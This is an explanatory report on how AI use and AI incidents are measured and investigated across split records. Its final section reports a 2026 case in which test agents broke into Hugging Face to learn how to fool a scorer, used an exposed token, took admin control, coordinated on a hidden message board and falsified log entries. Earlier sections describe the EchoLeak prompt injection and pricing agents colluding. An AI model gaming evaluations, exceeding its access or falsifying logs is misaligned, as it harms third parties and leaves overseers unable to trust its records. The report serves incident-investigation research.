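OpenRouter is a service that lets customers send requests to models from many developers, so its traffic data cover more than one company. According to Stein's summary of a study covering May to November 2025, programming accounted for 58% of the tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Agents' use of tools had grown to about 15% of tokens by late 2025. Roughly 47% of the traffic came from accounts billed in the United States.

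A coding agent that reads a whole program uses far more tokens than someone asking for a recipe, so 58% of tokens could be a much smaller share of tasks. OpenRouter's customers also chose to use a router, so they may not be typical of AI users. The data exclude the developers' own apps, requests sent directly to a developer, private copies and internal use.

Governments can survey firms about their use of AI. Stein and colleagues cite the US Census Bureau's survey, which helps the government study AI's effects on employment. Financial supervisors run narrower surveys of their own sector. A survey can cover companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, which developers' statistics cannot. But respondents may not know the answers, as when the owner of a small firm doesn't realize that its bookkeeping software includes an agent. Stein and colleagues add that surveys of users often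 fail to distinguish chatbots from agents.

Survey answers can be vague even when the respondent knows the facts. In a private survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey in mid-2025, 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents. That could mean one employee's trial or a system that pays every invoice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which cites the figure, warns that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

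### Counting the tools that agents use

Agents can act on the world only through tools, many of which programmers publish openly. Stein counted these public tools in a study for the UK AI Security Institute. Most agent developers support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software, and programs that offer tools through it are called MCP servers. Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and a registry called Smithery, and found 73,338 candidate servers. After he removed duplicates, unrelated code and entries with no clear description of their tools, he had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

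A language model then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein tracked this growth as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England.

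The method can give early warning. Somebody published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024. Anthropic added calendar tools to its chatbot four months later, and OpenAI added them to its own eight months after the server appeared. A financial regulator that sees payment tools multiplying could ask banks about these tools before most customers have heard of them.

Actual use is harder to infer. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. A download records an installation, but the agent might then call the tool many times or never. Because the figures are per server, Stein had to treat one installation as one use of every tool on it. The figures also exclude cached copies, tools that run on remote servers and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots. He suggests that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. He compared them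 with use counts from Smithery, where IT tools made up 80% of uses, compared with 90% in the download data, so the download data seem modestly biased towards programmers.

The location data are even less reliable. They come from one registry with mostly Western users, and the paper gives China's share as 5% in one place and 11% in another.

Download counts don't show what people do with general-purpose tools, whose share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%. A browser tool, for example, can look up the weather or empty a bank account. The counts also leave out companies' private tools. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start building their own tools as they need them. Agents may be moving in that direction, since 62% of new servers in February 2026 showed signs of AI assistance.

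### Scorecards

Scorecards measure what companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of an index that began in 2023, scores 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, compared with 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The 17-point fall exaggerates the change. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added new ones. They also scored four companies for the first time, which received 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without these four, the average would have been about 49. But some of the decline was probably real. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, and only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74%. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the accompanying paper, notes that companies that write their own reports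 and engage more with the researchers score considerably higher. The score therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into being scored.

Staufer and colleagues did a similar exercise for individual products. They looked for 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, as of the end of 2025, using public documents and correspondence with the companies. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and 135 of the 240 safety entries were empty. For 25 of the agents, the developer had published no results from internal safety tests. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. They did not test the agents themselves, and they excluded companies' internal systems and agents that do only one kind of work.

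Only seven of the 30 agents studied have published stable identifiers that a website could check, and traffic from six looks like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. This makes it harder for website owners to count visits by agents, which they should otherwise be well placed to do.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looks more directly at what happens after release. It reviews more than 150 documents from 13 organisations and rates progress on four practices. It rates the leading organisations' progress as "significant" in sharing usage information but "moderate" in reporting incidents and policy violations. The rest of the field's progress in reporting incidents and violations is rated "limited". Partnership on AI concludes that the public has more information on usage than ever but still doesn't know how common harms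 and serious incidents are. For example, developers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

A high score on any of these measures means that a company published something on the subject, not that the information is correct. None of the scorecards could have checked it against logs.

### Incident databases

To measure harm, outsiders rely mainly on databases of press reports. The main ones are the AI Incident Database, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, and the OECD's incidents and hazards monitor. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the first two take their material primarily from news and trade media, and the public can submit incidents for editors to review. The OECD's monitor uses software to group news articles about the same event. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*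 (2026) describes a fourth project, which uses language models to reclassify entries from the AI Incident Database and adds no incidents of its own. The older counts in the table are from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

| Database | How it finds entries | What it includes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Press reports and public submissions, which editors review | Harms and near harms | 657 in May 2024 |
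| AIAAIC | Press reports and public submissions, which editors review | Incidents and controversies | 905 in May 2024 |
| OECD monitor | Software that groups news articles | Incidents and hazards | About 18,489 in October 2026 |
| MIT tracker | Entries from the AI Incident Database | Same incidents, with new labels | No separate incidents |

The OECD's list is so much longer partly because it includes hazards, events that might have led to harm. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the three main databases as they stood in September 2026, removed the hazards and combined entries about the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016. About two thirds of them (6,129) were only in the OECD's monitor. The other 2,872 were in the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, which human editors maintain. The totals don't show how many of those 2,872 were also in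 the OECD's monitor, so they can't be used to estimate the overlap.

Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. The study also examined US securities filings, in which companies must describe risks that matter to investors. For half of the 1,901 incidents the researchers could match to filings, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media.

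McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would add their own cases. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. He explains that a company that writes an honest account of a harm may have to hand it over to people suing it. He now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This might well make products safer, but it would not add any incidents to the public databases.

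### Why a rising count is hard to read

A rising count of reported incidents can mean that each use has become more dangerous, that use has grown, or that people are reporting a larger share of incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations by estimating the trends in harm and in exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm to occur. If the plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100, they give no answer.

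Counts of AI incidents in the press show the trend accurately only if the press picks up the same share of incidents each year. If it picks up 5% in both years, the ratio between the two counts is right even though both counts are far too low. But media attention is rarely that steady. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention while others come and go or fade. According to the OECD's website, incidents have received more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither measure shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much people use AI.

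Incident counts depend on whether researchers count database entries or the cases those entries describe. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries described many cases, and one drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The researchers estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. Nearly all of the increase in estimated cases over 2024 comes from a few entries that summarise large numbers of conversations.

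Ranking incidents by severity doesn't solve this, because people disagree about severity too. When MIT asked two experts to rate the same ten incidents independently, their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Estimating the incidents that no list contains

In principle, researchers can use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second.

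Suppose that one database lists 400 incidents, another lists 300, and 60 appear on both. The second database has found 60 of the first one's 400 entries, or 15%. If it finds 15% of all incidents, its 300 entries must be 15% of the total, which gives

400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000.

The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 different incidents, so if the estimated total of 2,000 is right, about 1,360 are on neither list. Chance alone would make that total uncertain by about 400 in either direction.

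The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that appearing on one does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Databases compiled from the same newspapers violate this assumption. Suppose there were 4,000 incidents, the press covered half of them, and both databases use only press reports. The first lists 400 of the 2,000 covered incidents, or 20%, and the second lists 300, or 15%. The expected overlap is 20% × 15% × 2,000 = 60, as before, so the formula again gives 2,000, which is the number of incidents the press covered and only half the true total.

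The MIT tracker is the extreme case because all its entries come from the AI Incident Database. The formula would therefore put the number of incidents missing from that database at zero.

The estimate can also be too high. If researchers fail to recognise 15 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because the two databases give different dates, the overlap falls to 45 and the estimate rises to about 2,670. Lists that specialise in different countries or kinds of harm will also share too few entries and inflate the estimate. The existing databases' shared reliance on news probably matters more, though nobody can be sure without a list from a different kind of source, such as court records or insurance claims.

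A list of that kind could include incidents that a victim knew about but the press ignored, but not those that left a trace only in a company's private logs. If there were another 10,000 incidents recorded only in private logs, neither list could include them, and the estimate would still be 2,000. Open-weight models add another group of incidents that are hard to find. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that these models make it harder for even the developer to observe incidents. Sometimes the developer has the logs but takes months to look at them, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity tests.

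## Why do split records make incidents hard to diagnose?

To diagnose an incident, an investigator has to notice it, attribute it to a particular system, reconstruct the sequence of actions, find the cause, and check whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. Each step needs its own records, and different companies may hold them.

### Noticing the event and attributing it

In the earlier example of the agent that paid a forged invoice, the log looks fine because the agent found an invoice and sent the money, and the bank accepted the payment. Nobody has a reason to open the log until the real paper supplier complains.

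Automated monitors miss a larger share of incidents in AI services than in other cloud services. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common in the AI services (11.0% against 3.8%). Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap. Fluent wrong answers are also harder for software to detect than a server that has stopped responding, and users often had to report them.

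Once someone notices the harm, the investigator needs an identifier that connects the action to a system and an account. The bank knows which customer's credentials came with the payment, but not which model or session produced it. The developer has the session and the account, but doesn't know that anything went wrong. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this split as the main obstacle to tracing agents. A service can see everything an agent did to it and still not know whose agent it was. This happened to the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

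Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where the requests came from. The signature identifies the product, but the website would still have to ask OpenAI which customer was using it.

Chocron and colleagues propose a workaround in which an authorised investigator puts a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it, then asks the developer to search its logs for that string within a narrow period. In their tests, this identified the right session almost every time when the operator wasn't trying to evade it. For operators who rewrite incoming text, the researchers hide the signal in details that the agent needs for its task. The method requires an agent that is still active and a developer that keeps logs, so it can't trace a payment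 from last month or an agent whose model runs on its owner's machines.

### Rebuilding the sequence

An investigator who has found the right companies still has to combine their logs. This requires record linkage, which means matching different parties' entries about the same event, usually by a shared identifier and time. In the invented example below, a bookkeeping vendor operates the agent, and the bank is the service the agent contacted.

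| Log | Time | Identifier | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's operator | 09:14:02 | Task A7 | Read invoice 2291 |
| Agent's operator | 09:14:09 | Task A7 | Told bank to pay €4,200.00 to account 0417 |
| Agent's operator | 09:14:12 | Task A7 | Bank replied "accepted" |
| Bank | 11:14:05 | Customer 88 | Paid 420000 to 0417, reference 51902 |
| Bank | 11:14:31 | Customer 88 | Paid 420000 to 0417, reference 51903 |

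The bank made two payments, but the agent's log contains only one. Perhaps an employee also paid the invoice by hand. If the agent made payment 51902, it was fooled by the forgery. If it made payment 51903, it also failed to notice that someone had already paid the same invoice, which is a separate fault.

The different formats are the easiest problem to fix. The bank records times in its local time zone, two hours ahead of the operator's, and amounts in cents. A program comparing the raw entries would find no match, but an investigator who knows both conventions can convert them.

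Differences between the clocks are harder to resolve. After conversion, the bank's entries are at 09:14:05 and 09:14:31. According to the operator's log, the agent's payment must have reached the bank between 09:14:09 and 09:14:12, so neither entry fits. The logs don't show whether the bank's clock was 4 to 7 seconds slow, which would mean the agent made payment 51902, or 19 to 22 seconds fast, which would mean it made payment 51903.

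Much smaller errors cause the same trouble inside computer systems. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of a message that leaves one machine at 1,000 microseconds and takes 50 to arrive. The receiving machine's clock is 250 microseconds slow, so it records the arrival at 800, before the message was sent. Each timestamp looks normal on its own. *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (2026) produced impossible sequences like this by shifting one component's timestamps by a few milliseconds, even though the model took hundreds of milliseconds to respond. A clock error can also produce a sequence that is wrong but plausible, which doesn't alert the investigator to a problem the way an impossible one does.

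If the operator had sent the identifier "A7" with its instruction and the bank had stored it, the investigator could have matched the entries regardless of their timestamps. *Tracing and Metrics Design Patterns for Monitoring Cloud-native Applications* (2025) recommends that each record include the identifier of the step that caused it, so that software can put the records in order even when clocks differ. For agents that call other agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists fields that include an identifier for the whole task, the caller, the agent called, the time and the outcome.

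"Customer 88" doesn't solve the problem, even if the operator also knows the number, because it identifies the company and not the task. US market regulators had the same difficulty before they built the Consolidated Audit Trail, which links orders and trades across venues. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation from ten years earlier that regulators may be unable to link two sources that have no "key fields" in common, or whose key fields are not "sufficiently granular". They then have to match records by hand, which delays the investigation.

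*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "broken attribution chain" for what results when records don't join up across organisations. It recommends a shared identity system and a tamper-evident log in which each organisation signs its own entries. A signature commits an organisation to its account but, as the report acknowledges, doesn't prove that the account is true, so the bank could sign both of its entries and still have the time wrong.

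The law doesn't necessarily ensure that split records can be matched either. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but only the logs under their own control. Two companies could both comply and still hold logs that nobody can match.

### Finding the cause

A complete sequence of events shows what the agent did, but often not why. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) group the possible causes into system factors (such as training or standing instructions), contextual factors (such as a malicious email) and cognitive errors (such as overlooking a warning). They use "cognitive" only to describe the kind of mistake an investigator can observe, without assuming that agents think like people. They argue that investigators need three kinds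 of information to tell these causes apart.

| Information | What it includes | What it could settle about the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside text the model read, its written reasoning, its actions, times and identifiers | Whether the agent noticed that the supplier's bank details had changed |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, settings, a history of changes, and sometimes access to rerun the system | Whether a recent update had weakened a check on payments |
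| Tool information | Each tool's version, permissions, state and errors | Whether the banking tool had shown an earlier payment |

Public incident databases, which rely mainly on the press, lack all three. They typically record the industry, the type of harm and perhaps a broad technical cause. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports could include redacted logs, with complete logs available to investigators on request. They also want companies to keep logs longer when agents handle money or other risky tasks.

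Their case study is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed it. Public documents show that Copilot's filters missed both the malicious instructions and the outgoing data, but not whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's or distinguished them and followed them anyway. The first failure might require clearer labels on outside text, and the second might require different training. Without the logs, the model's reasoning and the history of changes, outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's fix addressed the cause.

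*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that investigators should know what the agent had stored in memory and how much autonomy it had in practice. For example, somebody at the company may have let the agent pay small invoices without approval, and a log of one session might not include that permission.

Diagnosing a failure is hard even with complete logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the decisive step was right in only 14.2%. Those models date from early 2025, and researchers have since trained specialised ones that do better. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a benchmark on which full traces improved results by up to 76.5% over partial traces that left out the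 agents' inputs. An investigator with only the bank's log has even less information than those partial traces provide, because the bank has no trace of the agent's work.

The model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. There may also be no single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that several studies consider the question of which step was decisive to be ill-posed. The forged invoice got past an email filter, an agent, an approval policy and a bank, and any of the four could have stopped the payment.

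### Checking whether it is happening elsewhere

Suppose the investigator finds that an update to the model made the agent more careless with invoices. Other customers may have the same problem, but their records are in other companies' systems. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases can combine incidents from many companies but don't contain logs, and that developers and deployers have only their own logs.

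An invented example shows how much this matters for rare faults. Ten companies use the same model, and each runs 50,000 tasks a week. On average, one task a week goes wrong at each company. Then an update raises the average to 2.5, or from 20 to 50 failures per million tasks. The actual number varies by chance from week to week. If failures are independent, the probability of exactly *k* failures in a week with an average of λ is

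e^(−λ) λᵏ / *k*!

A company wants an alarm that rarely goes off by accident, so it sets the threshold at four failures.

| | Average before | Average after | Alarm at | False alarms, per week | Chance of catching the fault in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | About 2% | 24% |
| All ten pooled | 10 | 25 | 18 | About 1.4% | 94% |

A single company would wait about four weeks on average for its alarm, while the pooled alarm would probably go off in the first week. Pooling works because it raises the average tenfold but raises the typical chance variation only about 3.2 times (the square root of ten).

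There is also about a 94% chance that at least one of the ten separate alarms would go off in the first week. But at least one would go off in about 17% of ordinary weeks, so a company that heard only its own alarm couldn't tell whether the model had changed. The companies could do much better by sharing only whether their alarms had gone off. If they investigated whenever two or more went off in the same week, they would have about a 74% chance of catching the fault, with false alarms in about 1.5% of weeks. They could therefore get much of the benefit of sharing data without handing over logs or even counts.

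The calculation assumes that the counts are independent. If criminals sent forged invoices to all ten companies in one week, the pooled count would jump even if the model hadn't changed. The companies must also define failure the same way, since a company that counted every rejected payment would dominate the total. And they must know how many tasks they ran, because the count rises with use.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many. Near misses would give an alarm more events to count, but the paper finds no widely adopted system for collecting them.

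A real fault may not spread evenly either. In August 2025 Anthropic began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. On Amazon's cloud platform the peak was 0.18%, and on Google's it was below 0.0004%, so a customer on Google's platform would probably never have noticed. Two overlapping faults didn't affect either cloud platform. Users' reports seemed to contradict each other, and Anthropic took about a month to fix the routing. Pooled records therefore need to show which channel each failure came through, or a large number of healthy requests could hide a serious fault in one channel.

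### Causes that no single log contains

Some harms come from interactions between agents that each work as their owners intended. Reid and colleagues describe an online marketplace in which sellers use AI agents to set prices. Nobody tells the agents to collude, but each learns that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so prices settle well above the competitive level. The harm is visible only when all the sellers' logs are read together, because each log on its own shows a series of sensible decisions.

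Something similar has already happened with simpler software in Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) uses this as its main example. Outsiders can notice the pattern from the prices alone, but the private logs matter for explaining it, because rising costs could also raise every seller's price. Reid and colleagues suggest monitoring prices across the marketplace and checking the agents' written reasoning for collusive logic.

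People who misuse AI can also spread their work over several providers, so that no provider's log contains all of it.

If hundreds of products rely on one model, a fault in it may look like hundreds of unrelated bugs, with each software vendor trying to fix its own code. Products that use different models may also fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

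Random guessing is a weak comparison, however, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answer to each question. Among its 38 models, shared errors were still modestly more common than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar structure and 0.086 for the least similar. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any such figure depends on the baseline and on which models and questions the researchers include. The evidence that errors overlap seems solid, but the amount of overlap has no single correct measure.

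*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to practical work. The researchers had agents from several companies write the same program and tested 48 of the results on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Taking the majority answer from groups of three programs still reduced average failures from 387 to 131.

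Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard. So if several products fail in the same way, the investigator can't assume that they use the same model. The same instruction or document might have caused the same error in different models, and the investigator would need the inputs as well as the model names to find out.

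### When a deployer's own logs are enough

A sceptic could reply that most incidents are local, so each deployer should keep good logs and investigate its own failures. This would be cheaper than linking records and would not give anyone else access to customers' data.

The sceptic is right about faults confined to one deployer. If only one of the ten companies in the example had the fault, the pooled average would rise from 10 to 11.5, and the pooled alarm would have only about a 5% chance of catching it in a given week, compared with 24% for the company's own alarm. Some faults are confined to one deployer even when the incident involves two organisations. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation with a seller. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees to a price above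 the new limit. The company's own records contain both the change and the agent's failure to check again.

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes Anthropic made between 4 March and 16 April. One was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning at every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it was doing things. Anthropic didn't need another company's logs to find these causes because it had the code, change history and usage records for its own product.

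Even so, Anthropic's own records were not quite enough. Its tests and its staff's everyday use didn't reproduce the problems at first, and the company says that users made the repairs possible by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples. When it later asked two of its models to review the faulty code, the newer one found the bug, but only when it had all the relevant code.

An organisation's own logs are therefore enough when it alone controls the system, the harm appears in its records or reaches it through complaints, and failures are common enough for it to notice. They aren't enough for the pricing agents, or for a rare fault spread across ten companies. In the invoice case, the vendor's log could show why the agent trusted the forgery, but only the bank's records could show which payment the agent made.

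Investigators can also collect logs from several companies one case at a time. Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods, including legal orders for records, are sufficient for individual incidents. But they object that each case needs its own permissions and expertise and brings its own delays, and that agents could cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

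## What did the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face breach show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Few AI incidents have such a full public record, because both companies published their findings and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' logs.

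Because the testing was internal, OpenAI had a record of almost everything the agents wrote and did. Hugging Face had the evidence of what the agents did to its systems. The first break-in was on 11 July, but the two companies did not realise they were investigating the same event until nine days later.

### The signs OpenAI had from May

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour back to May. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on a software service that many agents shared, asking for the file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, and the service became a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. On 13 May another agent looked for the same file on Hugging Face. It used a customer's access token, which works like a password and which the agent had found exposed on the internet.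 In Hugging Face's logs, the request would probably have appeared to come from that customer.

By late May an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test. They also noticed the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded and disabled the shared service. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

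According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant. The company had the logs, an alert and staff who had read part of the evidence, but the information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. Outsiders could not have made up for this because they had no access to these records.

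### Two companies investigate the same event

Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently, through a combination of alerts from its monitoring system, which uses language models to separate serious alerts from routine ones. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous system of agents ran the attack from start to finish, and the attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events. By then, the company had replaced the affected credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

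The agents were running inside OpenAI, which had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test and had never released the model behind most of them. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were and considered two other explanations, a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed and an open-weight model with no restrictions. A victim that considers only publicly available models has no reason to suspect one that its developer has kept internal.

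Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

Later in July Hugging Face published a fuller timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face could reconstruct so many because it recovered some of the agents' own logs while fighting off the attack, and later matched them with its platform's logs. The agents' logs came from a computing environment that another company's customer was renting, which the agents had taken over and used as their base. Without the agents' logs, Hugging Face would have had records of only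 the part of the attack that reached its servers.

OpenAI, meanwhile, thought it might be a victim. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, gives the date as 16 July. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate what agents were doing to its own infrastructure. This activity had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, and at first OpenAI saw no connection between the two.

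The companies made the connection through files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Its investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's shared service and the same outside account. Matching these identifiers was a form of record linkage, though nobody had designed them for that purpose. If the agents had kept the credentials somewhere else, the companies might have taken much longer to make the connection.

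The August report shows that OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to connect its internal alert, which was about something else, to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records too. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the company had caught the attack by itself. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days before that statement without knowing who was responsible, as The Record notes.

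### What the outside reviewers could see

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The unreleased model ran roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, ran the rest.

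The researchers could also read the agents' written reasoning, which changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI had given the same motive on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already believed that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no solution to steal. The two motives would look much the same to Hugging Face, since either would lead an agent to open files about the test.

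To prevent cheating, a developer might protect the answers better if agents are looking for them, but it should also remove tasks that nobody can solve if agents are getting stuck on them. OpenAI's figures support removing those tasks. No model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's August report still describes the cheating mainly as a search for solutions. The reviewers did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

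OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check coverage, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The check was sensible, but it could not detect agents that communicated only elsewhere.

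Some transcripts were missing part of an agent's activity, and none recorded the time of each action, so the reviewers had to estimate the times. They tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had created false entries that showed one command when the agent had run another. The reviewers found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

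OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' finding, unless OpenAI's monitors receive a different log from the one the reviewers were given. The disagreement matters because the main advantage of investigating internal use is that one company has the whole record. If agents can change that record, an investigator may need a copy the agents can't access, or evidence from another organisation.

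Most transcripts were also too long for people to read. The reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The reviewers found that the model's analysis overlooked a large amount of data and described agents' behaviour too charitably. They expected to have missed other errors, but could not have done the work in six days without the model.

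OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope also excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the published version, and it allowed no more than thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The reviewers state that the redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But the public can't check the finding about motive, because it depends on reasoning that only OpenAI and three outsiders have read at length.

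### What other outsiders found in public traces

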